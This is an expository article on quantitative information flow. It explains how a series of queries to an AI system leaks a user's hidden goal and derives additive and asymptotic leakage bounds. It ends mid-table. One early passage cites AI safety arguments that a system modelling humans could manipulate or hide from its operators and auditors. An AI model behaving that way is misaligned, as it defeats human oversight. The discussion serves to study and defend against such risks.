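# How information leakage accumulates over sequential and adaptively chosen queries

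## How a series of queries reveals what a person wants

Information leakage is what an observer learns about a hidden fact from data that depends on that fact. For example, the time a computer takes to encrypt a password depends slightly on the password, so an attacker who times many encryptions can narrow the password down. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures leakage in bits or as the improvement in the attacker's chance of guessing right. A single observation often reveals very little, but attackers usually make more than one, and much of the field's work concerns how small leaks add up.

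The questions a person asks an AI system also depend on a hidden fact, the person's goal. Suppose a chemist is developing a polymer membrane with the help of an AI system that its provider has restricted to materials science. She does not want the system or its provider to know whether the membrane is for a fuel cell or a desalination plant, so she never states its purpose. But questions about heat come up somewhat more often in work on fuel cells, and questions about salt in work on desalination, so anyone who reads enough of her queries will start to think one purpose is more likely.

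### Reasons for keeping a system ignorant of people

The chemist's reason for secrecy is commercial. Some AI safety researchers have a broader reason, which is that they would like highly capable systems to have little information about people in general. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that independent audits of a system depend on the system having little information about the auditors. Its main example is a system that designs a city's transit network, which its operators test on invented cities until they approve of the designs. If the system has a detailed model of human judgement, their approval is weak evidence, because a design may only look good to the people who check it. If the system models transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good.

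Their other main argument is that a bug in a system whose goals refer to human preferences could have much worse results than a bug in a system that solves puzzles. For example, a bug could reverse the sign of the system's objective. An accurate psychological model would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate its operators or hide from them.

Related proposals appear on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want). *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but does not model minds beyond a permitted level of detail. *Task-directed AGI* lists a narrower problem called "epistemic exclusion", which is how to build an AI that never learns one particular thing, whatever else it learns. The chemist's wish is of this narrower kind.

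Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive. They acknowledge the difficulty that even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them, and a request to design a transit system clearly does. Their concern is knowledge of human judgement in general, and knowing that one chemist works on fuel cells would hardly help a system deceive an auditor. Her queries matter to their argument because they are one way that a system meant to have information only about materials also gains information about people.

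Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, raises a serious objection to relying on a system's ignorance about people for safety. He considers withholding information about people from a system so that it learns to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. He doubts the ignorance would last, since human artifacts in the system's environment already reveal how people reason. More generally, he worries about "security through obscurity" whenever alignment depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He prefers methods that still work when the system has a good model of humans.

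The chemist's goal is a fixed fact of this sort. It stays the same while the systems that read her queries improve, which is a good reason both to have safeguards besides secrecy and to measure leakage properly. The measures defined below put an upper limit on what any observer can infer, with any amount of computing power, provided that the calculation covers everything the observer sees. A more capable observer can still gain by noticing patterns that the calculation left out.

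### Secret, channel and belief

The secret, *X*, is the fixed fact that the observer tries to learn, in this case the chemist's goal. The observer is anyone who sees the queries and draws inferences from them, whether the AI system, its provider or someone watching the network. The observer sees *Y*. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) describes the link between *X* and *Y* as a channel, a table that gives the probability *p(y|x)* of each observation *y* for each value *x* of the secret.

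A simple version of the chemist's case has two equally likely goals, and each of her queries carries a cue that points to the true goal with probability 0.6. The channel for one query is then:

| Goal | Query mentions heat | Query mentions salt |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cell | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Desalination | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Before seeing anything, the observer holds a prior belief, the probability *p(x)* of each goal. After an observation, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior belief:

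$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

With equal priors, a query that mentions heat raises the probability of "fuel cell" from 0.5 to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A query that mentions salt instead lowers it to 0.4.

The table records only one cue from each query. An observer who reads the full text, including its vocabulary, its units and the materials it names, can learn more. Processing an observation, for example by reducing a text to a single cue, can never increase what it leaks. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) lists this among the properties that any sensible measure of leakage must have. The leakage figure for one cue is therefore a lower limit on what the whole query leaks to an observer who sees it.

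The secret must also be something that could have been different. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that mutual information is hard to apply to "what humans are like", because nobody can repeat a system's training in many worlds with different humans. One user's goal does not raise this problem, because people with other goals use the same system, and their queries show how the cues vary with the goal.

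### Three measures of what one query gives away

**Mutual information** is the average fall in the observer's uncertainty about the secret, where Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, write it as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

An observer who considers two goals equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. After either cue, the observer gives one goal a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. One query therefore leaks 0.029 bits.

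Mutual information can be a misleading measure of how easily an observer can guess a secret. Issa and colleagues repeat a well-known example, shown here with a secret of 64 random bits. One program prints the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints only the number 1. A second program always prints the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so by this measure the second leaks more. Yet an observer of the first program can guess the whole secret correctly at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second still has 55 unknown bits to guess.

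**Min-entropy leakage** deals with guessing directly. It compares the observer's chance of naming the secret in one try before and after the observation, assuming that the observer always picks the most probable value. Braun and colleagues give the two chances, and the leakage is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$L(X;Y) = \log_2 \frac{\sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{\max_x p(x)}$$

The chemist's observer is right half the time without any query and 60 percent of the time with one. The ratio is 1.2, and its logarithm is 0.263 bits.

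This measure depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the observer already believes "fuel cell" with probability 0.7. A query about heat raises that belief to 0.78, and a query about salt lowers it to 0.61. The best guess is "fuel cell" in both cases, so the chance of a correct guess stays at 0.7 and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The mutual information is still 0.024 bits, because either query changes the observer's belief.

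**Maximal leakage** removes the dependence on how likely each goal was beforehand. Issa and colleagues define it for an observer who may want to guess any function of the secret, including a randomized one, that is, any further fact with a probability that depends on the secret. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can improve such a guess. This looks impossible to calculate, because there are infinitely many such facts, but they prove that the answer has a short formula:

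$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Y) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(y \mid x)$$

One adds up the largest entry in each column of the channel table. For the chemist, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and its base-2 logarithm is again 0.263 bits. The result is the same for any prior that leaves both goals possible.

The proof works by splitting the more probable values of the secret into smaller pieces, as the lopsided prior illustrates. Let "fuel cell" have probability 0.7 as before, and suppose that the observer wants to know which customer the membrane is for. Three customers might want the fuel-cell membrane, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and one customer, with probability 0.3, might want the desalination membrane. A blind guess is right with probability 0.3. An observer who sees a query can name one of the larger fuel-cell customers after a mention of heat and the desalination customer after a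 mention of salt. That guess is right with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the probability for a blind guess, even though the same cue did not improve a guess at the goal.

If the maximal leakage is at most *ℓ* bits, seeing the data improves any observer's chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret by at most a factor of 2^ℓ. Maximal leakage has the same value if the observer may guess several times, needs only to come close, or decides what to guess after seeing the data.

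| Measure, in bits for one query | Goals equally likely | "Fuel cell" at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.263 | 0 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.263 | 0.263 |

Braun and colleagues prove that min-entropy leakage is highest at a uniform prior, where it equals the logarithm of the same sum of column maxima. This is why the two guessing measures agree when the goals are equally likely.

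The figures 0.029 and 0.263 differ so much for the same query because Shannon entropy is nearly flat around even odds, while the chance of a correct guess rises in step with the belief. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore removes only about 3 percent of the uncertainty. If the cue is right with probability 0.5 + *δ*, mutual information is roughly 2.9*δ*² bits for small *δ*, whereas the guessing measures are roughly 2.9*δ* bits. Weakening the cue from 0.6 to 0.55 cuts mutual information to a quarter, about 0.007 bits, but only about halves the guessing measures, to 0.138 bits. As the cue gets weaker, the ratio of the guessing measures to mutual information grows without limit. Issa and colleagues use this channel to show that maximal leakage can exceed any fixed multiple of mutual information.

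So a certificate that each query leaks only a few hundredths of a bit of mutual information would be less reassuring to the chemist than it sounds. The right measure depends on what the observer can do with a guess. Min-entropy leakage describes a rival who must bet on one goal. If she does not know what the rival is after, maximal leakage is the safer choice. Taylor and colleagues argue that no single measure suits every application, and give the example of a password thief, whose gain from the same observation depends on how many attempts the login page allows.

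All three figures are averages over what the observer might see, and the result for a particular pair of queries can be quite different. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record and the publisher flips each answer with probability 1/6. An observer who sees one "No" from a participant can be five-sixths sure that the participant has no record. If a second answer, flipped independently with the same probability, is "Yes", the odds return to even. The observer then knows less after two answers than after one, although on average further answers never reduce the leakage.

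### Repeated, prepared and adaptive queries

Most of the theory covers cases where the observer asks the questions. Taylor and colleagues describe a data collector who holds health records and adds noise to each reply. An outsider who is allowed to ask repeatedly can combine the replies and undo much of the protection. The chemist, by contrast, holds the secret and sends the queries herself, while the observer reads them. The same mathematics applies, with her queries in place of the noisy replies, because it requires only the table that links the secret to what the observer sees.

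The simplest stream is the same query repeated. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini (2014), in *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks*, study an attacker who makes a single guess after *n* independent runs of a system whose secret stays fixed. Repeating a query here means using the same channel with a fresh random draw each time. The observer therefore gets two independent cues if the chemist writes two separate questions, each mentioning heat or salt with the probabilities in the table, whereas a second copy of an identical text may tell the observer nothing new.

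A more realistic stream consists of different queries fixed in advance. The chemist might write twenty questions on Monday and send them one by one, without changing them in response to the answers. A question about sealants may reveal more about her goal than a question about prices, so each has its own table. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, represent such a plan as a list of actions, in which the next action depends only on how many came before. They also assume that, for a given secret, the responses are independent of one another. This assumption fits a device better than a person, because a chemist who has just had a full answer about heat has less reason to ask about heat again.

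In an adaptive stream, earlier answers affect later queries. Boreale and Pampaloni call the rule for choosing the next action a strategy. It assigns an action to each possible history of responses and can be drawn as a tree that branches at every response. How much an observer gains by choosing actions this way needs separate proofs, but it matters from the start who is adapting.

The observer may be the one who chooses the queries. Boreale and Pampaloni's attacker chooses each question based on the replies so far and updates a belief about the secret after every reply. Köpf and Basin model the same kind of attacker and express the remaining uncertainty about the secret as a function of the number of interactions. An AI system is in this position when it asks a chemist a clarifying question, such as what temperature her membrane has to withstand, and chooses the next question based on her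 reply.

The chemist may instead be the one who adapts. She reads an answer, finds that one polymer is too brittle and asks about another. Even if the system isn't probing for information, her follow-up can reveal more than a prepared question would, because what she chooses to pursue depends on her goal. She can also adapt to reveal less, by dropping a line of questions once she thinks it has become too telling.

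Finally, the system's answers can shape her next query even when the system asks her nothing. If an answer lists three uses of a polymer, she may follow up on one of them, and her choice reveals something about what she wants. Two doctoral theses on quantitative information flow study this kind of feedback in general. Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, describes systems in which secrets influence observations through the channel and observations influence later secrets through feedback. Ordinary mutual information counts both influences together. Alvim (2011), in *Formal approaches to information hiding*, argues that only the flow from secrets to observations is leakage. Both theses propose measuring that flow with directed information, which is essentially mutual information minus the dependence of each new secret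 on earlier observations.

Unlike their secrets, which can change during an exchange, the chemist's goal stays fixed. An answer can change what she asks next but not what the membrane is for, so the mutual information between her goal and the complete exchange still measures how much, on average, the observer has learned about that goal.

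## Proofs for queries fixed in advance

If the chemist writes all her questions on Monday and sends them regardless of the answers, the observer gets observations *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ, which all depend on one goal. The natural way to bound what they reveal is to measure the leakage from each query separately and add up the results. This bound holds for mutual information if the queries meet an independence condition, but it can fail for the chance of a correct guess. In long streams, the sum far exceeds the true leakage with either measure.

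### Adding up mutual information

Mutual information is a fall in uncertainty, so one can follow the fall query by query. Let *H*(*X*) be the observer's uncertainty about the goal at the start, and *H*(*X* | *Y*₁) the average uncertainty that remains after the first query. The first query leaks the difference between the two. The second leaks *H*(*X* | *Y*₁) − *H*(*X* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂), and so on down the list. When one adds these differences, every intermediate term cancels, and only the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end remains. This is the chain rule:

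$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Each term on the right is the average information query *i* adds for an observer who has already seen the earlier queries. The rule is exact and holds for any stream, but it is awkward to use because each term depends on everything before it.

To replace these terms with the leakage of single queries, one needs conditional independence: once the goal is fixed, the cue in one query must not affect the chances of the cue in another. Mutual information is symmetric, so each term is also a fall in uncertainty about the query:

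$$I(X;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})=H(Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})-H(Y_i\mid X,Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Under conditional independence, someone who knows the goal learns nothing more about query *i* from the earlier ones, so the last term is simply *H*(*Yᵢ* | *X*). The term before it is at most *H*(*Yᵢ*), since extra information never raises uncertainty on average. The whole expression is therefore at most *H*(*Yᵢ*) − *H*(*Yᵢ* | *X*), which is the leakage of query *i* on its own. Adding over all the queries gives the additive bound:

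$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X;Y_i)$$

The queries may have different tables, so the bound covers a mixed list of questions about sealants, prices and heat. The proof also shows that each step overstates the leakage by *H*(*Yᵢ*) − *H*(*Yᵢ* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ᵢ₋₁), the part of the new query that the observer could already have predicted. With the chemist's 0.6 cue and two equally likely goals, two queries leak 0.0569 bits and the bound is 0.0581, so the observer could have predicted very little of the second query from the first.

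A minimum number of queries follows directly. If a secret has *H* bits of uncertainty and no query leaks more than *b* bits, then *n* queries leak at most *nb* bits, and nobody can learn the whole secret unless

$$n\ge\frac{H}{b}$$

A secret drawn evenly from about a million possibilities has 20 bits, so if each query leaks half a bit, revealing the secret takes at least 40 queries. The chemist's secret has 1 bit and her queries leak 0.029 bits each, so she needs at least 35.

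Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error to uncertainty, gives the minimum an observer must learn when some chance of error is acceptable. For two possible goals, an observer who errs with probability *ε* (at most one half) can have at most *h*(*ε*) bits of uncertainty left, where *h*(*ε*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *ε*. The observer must then have learned at least 1 − *h*(*ε*) bits. To be right about the chemist's goal 95 percent of the time, the observer needs at least 0.714 bits, which takes at least 25 queries. The observer's best strategy is to count the cues and choose the goal that more of them support. This takes 67 queries to reach 95 percent, so the minimum is valid but understates how long the chemist is safe.

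### When separate queries leak nothing

Conditional independence is easy to violate. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives the example of a system that outputs a random bit and then a second bit indicating whether the first differs from the secret. Each bit alone is uniformly random and leaks nothing, but the two together reveal the secret completely.

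This can happen in ordinary conversation. Suppose the chemist first asks for a general comparison of heat resistance and salt resistance, and tosses a coin to decide which to name first. Her second message asks for more detail on "the first one" or "the second one", whichever matters for her membrane. Neither the order in the first message nor the second message alone reveals her goal, but anyone who has both messages knows what she is working on. She could have planned both on Monday, so the leak does not depend on adapting to answers.

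The chain rule still gives the right total here, with 0 bits for the first message and 1 bit for the second given the first. A provider that certified queries one at a time would miss this bit, because neither message leaks anything when measured alone.

### Why guesses are harder to add up

Many observers care about guessing correctly rather than about uncertainty in bits. Kawamoto and colleagues prove bounds for this case using g-leakage, a generalisation of min-entropy leakage. A gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) gives a score between 0 and 1 for guessing *w* when the secret is *x*. For example, a rival might score 1 for naming the chemist's exact product and 0.5 for naming only the right industry. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the best expected score. If only an exact guess scores, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. If the rival may name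 *k* products and scores when the right one is among them, g-leakage describes an observer with *k* attempts.

The proof for exact guesses is short. Take two conditionally independent queries with tables *p*₁ and *p*₂. An observer who has seen *y*₁ and *y*₂ picks the goal *x* that maximises *p(x)p₁(y₁|x)p₂(y₂|x)*. One can rewrite that product as

$$\frac{\big[p(x)\,p_1(y_1\mid x)\big]\big[p(x)\,p_2(y_2\mid x)\big]}{p(x)}$$

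Each bracket is at most its largest value over all goals, and the denominator is at least the prior probability of the least likely goal, *p*_min. If one adds up over all pairs of observations, the chance of a correct guess after both queries is at most the product of the chances after each one, divided by *p*_min. Comparing with a blind guess, which is right with probability *p*_max, and taking logarithms gives

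$$L(X;Y_1,Y_2)\le L(X;Y_1)+L(X;Y_2)+\log_2\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}$$

Each further query adds its own leakage and another copy of the last term. The proof is the same for a general gain function, except that this term becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the best blind score to the smallest nonzero value of *p(x)g(w,x)*.

If all the goals are equally likely, the correction is zero and the min-entropy leakages add. Min-entropy leakage is also highest for a uniform prior, so the maximum leakage of two queries together is at most the sum of their individual maximums. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this form of the bound to Espinoza and Smith's *Min-entropy as a resource* (2013).

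When the goals are not equally likely, the correction is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose again that the observer starts with "fuel cell" at 0.7 and "desalination" at 0.3, so the odds are about 2.33 to 1 in favour of fuel cell. Each mention of salt multiplies the odds of desalination by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Fuel cell is still ahead after one mention, and only just ahead after two, when the combined factor is 2.25. After three the factor is 3.375, and the observer switches to desalination.

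So for one or two queries the best guess is "fuel cell" whatever the chemist writes, and the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. For three queries the observer is right with probability

$$0.7\times(1-0.4^3)+0.3\times0.6^3=0.72$$

which is 1.029 times the blind chance of 0.7, or 0.041 bits of leakage. Three queries that leak nothing singly leak something together, even though they are conditionally independent. Any rule that computes the total from the single-query figures alone would have only zeros to work with.

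With the correction, the bound is valid but too loose to be useful. For these odds, the correction adds log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits, for every query after the first. An observer who learned the goal with certainty would gain only log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example with a more uneven prior, 0.1 and 0.9, and a cue that is right nine times in ten. One observation leaks nothing and two leak 0.111 bits, but their bound for two is 3.17 bits. They acknowledge that the inequality isn't helpful when the prior is far from uniform.

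### Why maximal leakage can be added

Maximal leakage does not have this problem, because its formula contains no prior. For two conditionally independent queries,

$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}\max_x p_1(y_1\mid x)\,p_2(y_2\mid x)\le\Big(\sum_{y_1}\max_x p_1(y_1\mid x)\Big)\Big(\sum_{y_2}\max_x p_2(y_2\mid x)\Big)$$

because the largest value of a product is never more than the product of the largest values. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a sum, with no correction.

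Another, more intuitive reason is that the measure Issa and colleagues define covers guesses at any fact that depends on the secret, such as the chemist's customer, so it counts 0.263 bits from the first query. It therefore already covers the gain that appears in min-entropy leakage only at the third query.

Adding the leakages of individual queries can overestimate their combined leakage. Three queries have a maximal leakage of 0.374 bits, less than half the sum of 0.789. Two queries have the same maximal leakage as one. The reason is easiest to see under a uniform prior, where maximal and min-entropy leakage are equal. A second cue either supports the observer's first guess or cancels it and leaves a tie. Either way, the observer has no reason to change the guess, so the chance of being right stays at 0.6. Kawamoto and colleagues' stronger cue likewise leaks 0.848 bits whether the observer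 sees it once or twice, although the sum for two viewings is 1.696 bits.

### Repeating one query

The sum is an especially loose bound when a person repeats one kind of query many times. Work on timing attacks against servers that decrypt messages with a secret key produced a better bound. A common defence called blinding randomises each message before decryption, so the attacker can neither choose nor know what the server is processing. Every measurement then comes from the same channel with fresh randomness, as when the chemist keeps repeating a query in new words.

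For a fixed key, the probability of a sequence of times is a product with one factor per measurement, so the order of the measurements does not affect it. Two sequences with the same count of each time are therefore equally probable for every key and lead to the same belief about the key. An attacker who keeps only the counts, such as 312 fast runs and 688 slow ones, loses no information about the key.

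There are far fewer lists of counts than sequences. With *m* possible outcomes and *n* repetitions, there are *mⁿ* sequences, but *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* gives the number of possible count lists as only

$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

This number limits the leakage. Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest probabilities in each column, and no probability is more than 1, so the sum cannot exceed the number of columns. With 5 possible outcomes and 1,000 repetitions, there are about 42 billion count lists, so the leakage is at most about 35 bits. A bound based only on the five possible values of each measurement would add log₂ 5 bits per repetition, for a total of 2,322 bits. Doubling the repetitions to 2,000 doubles that total but adds only about 4 bits to the count-list bound.

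Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) published a slightly looser version of this bound, *m* log₂(*n* + 1), which comes to 50 bits in the example. They used it to design a defence, known as bucketing, that rounds running times up to a few fixed values. Using fewer values strengthens the guarantee but lengthens the delays. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) derived tighter limits, stated directly in terms of an attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try.

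Even the exact number of possible count lists gives too high a limit, because using it assumes that some key could make each list certain. With two outcomes and 1,000 runs, there are 1,001 possible counts, which would allow 10 bits. But no key gives an exact 500–500 split a probability above about 2.5 percent. The highest possible probabilities of all the counts add up to about 40, so a channel with two outcomes can leak at most 5.3 bits in 1,000 runs. Smith and Smith (2017) later wrote a paper on tight bounds for repeated independent runs.

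For short streams, adding can still give a tighter bound than counting. With the chemist's 0.6 cue, adding bounds the maximal leakage from *n* queries at 0.263*n* bits, and counting bounds it at log₂(*n* + 1) bits. The counting bound is smaller only from the sixteenth query onwards.

The counting bound also has two limitations for people who write in ordinary language. It requires the same table for every query, because otherwise the order matters. If the chemist sends twenty different questions once each, an observer needs to remember which cue came with which question, so the number of relevant records stays high. The bound also requires few possible outcomes. A network observer who can tell only whether each message is short, medium or long has three, but a provider that reads the full text has so many that the bound is far above the size of any plausible secret and doesn't help the chemist.

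### Where the leakage stops

All the bounds so far keep rising with *n*, but the leakage, measured as mutual information, cannot exceed the observer's initial uncertainty about the secret, which is 1 bit for the chemist's two equally likely goals. It often levels off lower, because some values of the secret produce the same distribution of outputs.

Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, measured a system's resistance by the uncertainty about the key that remains after *n* measurements. Computing this directly takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, so they derived its exact limit as *n* goes to infinity. For any one key, the share of measurements with each outcome converges to the probability of that outcome given that key. An attacker with unlimited measurements therefore learns the key's whole row in the channel table and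 nothing else, so the attacker can't tell apart keys that have the same row.

They group keys with identical rows into classes. The attacker's remaining uncertainty tends to the average uncertainty about the key for someone who knows its class. For example, suppose each measurement reveals one bit of the key, at a random position unknown to the attacker. In the long run, the attacker learns what share of the bits are ones but not where they are. A 4-bit key then leaks 2.03 bits on average, and the other 1.97 bits stay hidden.

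The chemist could benefit in the same way. Suppose a third possible goal is a membrane for an electrolyser (a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen), and that work on electrolysers also mentions heat with probability 0.6. If all three goals are equally likely, the observer starts with 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The cues can eventually separate desalination from the other two goals, which leaks 0.918 bits, but no number of cues would separate fuel cells from electrolysers.

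*Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* proves that, in the long run, the observer identifies the secret's class and guesses its most likely member. The chance of guessing right tends to the sum of each class's highest prior probability. If all secrets are equally likely, the min-entropy leakage tends to the logarithm of the number of classes. The three membranes form two classes, so the leakage tends to 1 bit and the chance of guessing right tends to two in three.

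The paper applies this to a 1,024-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. If the running time depends only on how many ones the key contains, there are at most 1,025 classes, and an attacker gains at most 10 bits of min-entropy however long the attack lasts. Without that condition, the leak can be much larger. Backes and Köpf found a circuit for a related calculation whose running times eventually reveal the entire key.

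The chemist should be equally careful about such limits. Mentions of heat and salt may not distinguish fuel cells from electrolysers, even if the catalysts named in the same messages easily do.

### How quickly it gets there

The speed depends on how similar the rows are. The relevant measure of similarity between two rows *P* and *Q* is the Chernoff information:

$$C(P,Q)=-\min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\log_2\sum_y P(y)^{\lambda}\,Q(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

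It is zero when the rows are the same and infinite when no observation is possible under both, in which case a single query settles the matter. For the chemist's two original goals the minimum is at *λ* = ½, by symmetry, and

$$C=-\log_2\!\big(2\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\big)=0.0294\text{ bits}$$

This number measures how quickly the observer's chance of being misled falls as queries accumulate. A fuel-cell chemist misleads the observer when she happens to mention salt more often than heat. The most likely way to come close to this is for her to mention them equally often. In a long stream, each extra query lowers the probability of such an even split by a factor of about 2^0.0294, or roughly 2 percent. The observer's remaining uncertainty falls at the same rate, halving about every 34 queries.

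Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, prove this for any finite number of secrets, once one has merged those with identical rows:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}-\frac1n\log_2\big(H(X)-I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\big)=\min_{x\ne x'}C(P_x,P_{x'})$$

Here *P*ₓ is the row for secret *x*. The expression inside the logarithm is what the observer still doesn't know, and the pair of secrets hardest to tell apart determines how fast it shrinks. The proof again uses the counts. The number of count lists grows only as a power of *n*, while the probability of any misleading list falls exponentially, so for large *n* the most likely misleading list determines the rate.

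Wu and colleagues obtain the same rate for maximal leakage, and Taylor and colleagues extend it to a general class of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and g-leakage. This is surprising because the measures differ so much at the start. For one of the chemist's queries, maximal leakage is nine times the mutual information, yet both approach their limits at the same exponential rate.

Wu and colleagues contrast their theorem with composition theorems for differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Those theorems start from a privacy level for each release and assume the worst channels with that level. The theorem of Wu and colleagues instead assumes that the exact table is known. They call the simple additive bounds "weak" because the sum grows without limit while the leakage levels off.

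A theorem about the limit may be a poor guide to the first few dozen queries. Wu and colleagues report that the upper and lower bounds in their proofs are often far apart for moderate *n*. The pair of secrets that is hardest to tell apart may also hardly matter. *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* gives an example with four secrets, two of which have a combined probability of only two in a billion. One of these rare secrets has almost the same row as a common one, and at the guaranteed rate it would take billions of observations to separate the two. But an attacker who ignores that rare secret has an error probability of about two in a billion after 350 observations, so the leakage is complete for any practical purpose long before the theorem's rate would suggest.

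Even when all the secrets matter, a guaranteed rate can understate how fast the attacker's error falls. The same paper examines Crowds, a protocol that conceals who sent a message by having users pass it among themselves at random before delivering it. In its example with 20 users, the person an attacker catches passing on the message is the true sender with probability 0.468 and each other user with probability 0.028. If the same person keeps sending, the paper guarantees that the attacker's error is at most 1 percent after 1,000 rounds. The Chernoff information between any two senders is 0.448 bits, so adding up the chances of confusing the sender with each of the 19 others gives an error below 1 percent after only 25 rounds.

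The looseness is dangerous here because the guarantee is for the attacker. A guaranteed rate limits how long the observer can remain ignorant, and since this one is loose, someone who mistook the 1,000 rounds for a safe allowance would lose their anonymity long before using it up. A loose additive bound only makes the chemist more cautious than she needs to be, because it limits how much an observer can learn.

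### Nine queries about the membrane

For two equally likely goals and a 0.6 cue, the exact leakage is easy to compute, so one can compare it directly with the bounds. After nine queries, the observer names the goal that at least five of the cues support. The probability that this is right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k}=0.733$$

A blind guess is right half the time, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.733/0.5), or 0.553 bits. Adding up the maximal leakage of the nine queries gives 2.37 bits, more than four times as much, though the secret is only 1 bit. The counting bound is even looser for a stream this short, at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. We can cap either bound at 1 bit, but that still allows the observer to learn the whole secret.

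| Queries | Mutual information | Sum over single queries | Min-entropy leakage | Sum over single queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.374 | 0.789 |
| 9 | 0.226 | 0.261 | 0.553 | 2.367 |
| 25 | 0.493 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 6.576 |

The sum is much closer for mutual information, only 16 percent too high after nine queries. Random variation in the cues explains the difference. In a stream of *n* queries, the surplus of correct cues over wrong ones grows in proportion to *n*, but the random variation around it grows with the square root of *n*. The observer's advantage over a coin toss therefore grows roughly with the square root of *n* at first, whereas the sum of the guessing measures grows in proportion to *n*. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage, so it does grow almost in proportion to *n* while the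 leakage is small.

The chemist can get a better limit on guesses by adding mutual information instead of guessing measures, then converting the total at the end. Nine queries leak at most 0.261 bits of mutual information, so at least 0.739 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, an observer with that much uncertainty between two goals must be wrong at least 20.8 percent of the time. The chance of a correct guess is then at most 0.792, and the min-entropy leakage is at most 0.66 bits, compared with the true value of 0.553. The method stops working at the thirty-fifth query, when the sum passes 1 bit and the observer is right almost nine times in ten.

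## Proofs for queries that depend on earlier answers

Choosing each query based on earlier answers can let an observer learn a secret with far fewer queries, though in some cases it makes no difference. It never increases the maximum an observer can learn in the long run. The additive bounds still hold, provided that the limit on each query applies after every possible sequence of earlier queries and answers.

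### Attacks as trees

Köpf and Basin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (2007), describe an attacker who sends messages to a device that holds a secret key. The same key and message always produce the same response. Each message therefore sorts the keys into groups, and the attacker learns from the response which group contains the right key. The attacker's strategy is a tree whose root is the set of all keys. At each node the attacker picks a message, and a branch leads to each group that the response might indicate.

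Their example has four keys and three messages. The first message separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An attacker who starts with the second message and then picks the one that divides the remaining pair finds any key in two steps. An attacker who must choose the messages in advance needs all three.

Boreale and Pampaloni extend the model to noisy responses, which shift the attacker's belief without ruling keys out. Each node of their attack tree represents the attacker's belief at that point, and each branch is labelled with the probability of the response it represents.

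### Sixteen possible membranes

Suppose the chemist's membrane is one of 16 equally likely products, so her secret contains 4 bits, and each product must withstand a different temperature. The AI system can ask whether hers must withstand more than a given temperature, and she answers truthfully. There are 15 useful thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring temperatures.

If the system adapts, it asks about the middle threshold first, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and identifies the product in four questions. A list of questions fixed in advance must cover all 15 thresholds. For example, only one threshold lies between the seventh and eighth products, so those two can't be distinguished if the list omits it.

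| Threshold questions | Bits learned, adaptive | Bits learned, fixed | Chance of naming the product, adaptive | Chance of naming the product, fixed |
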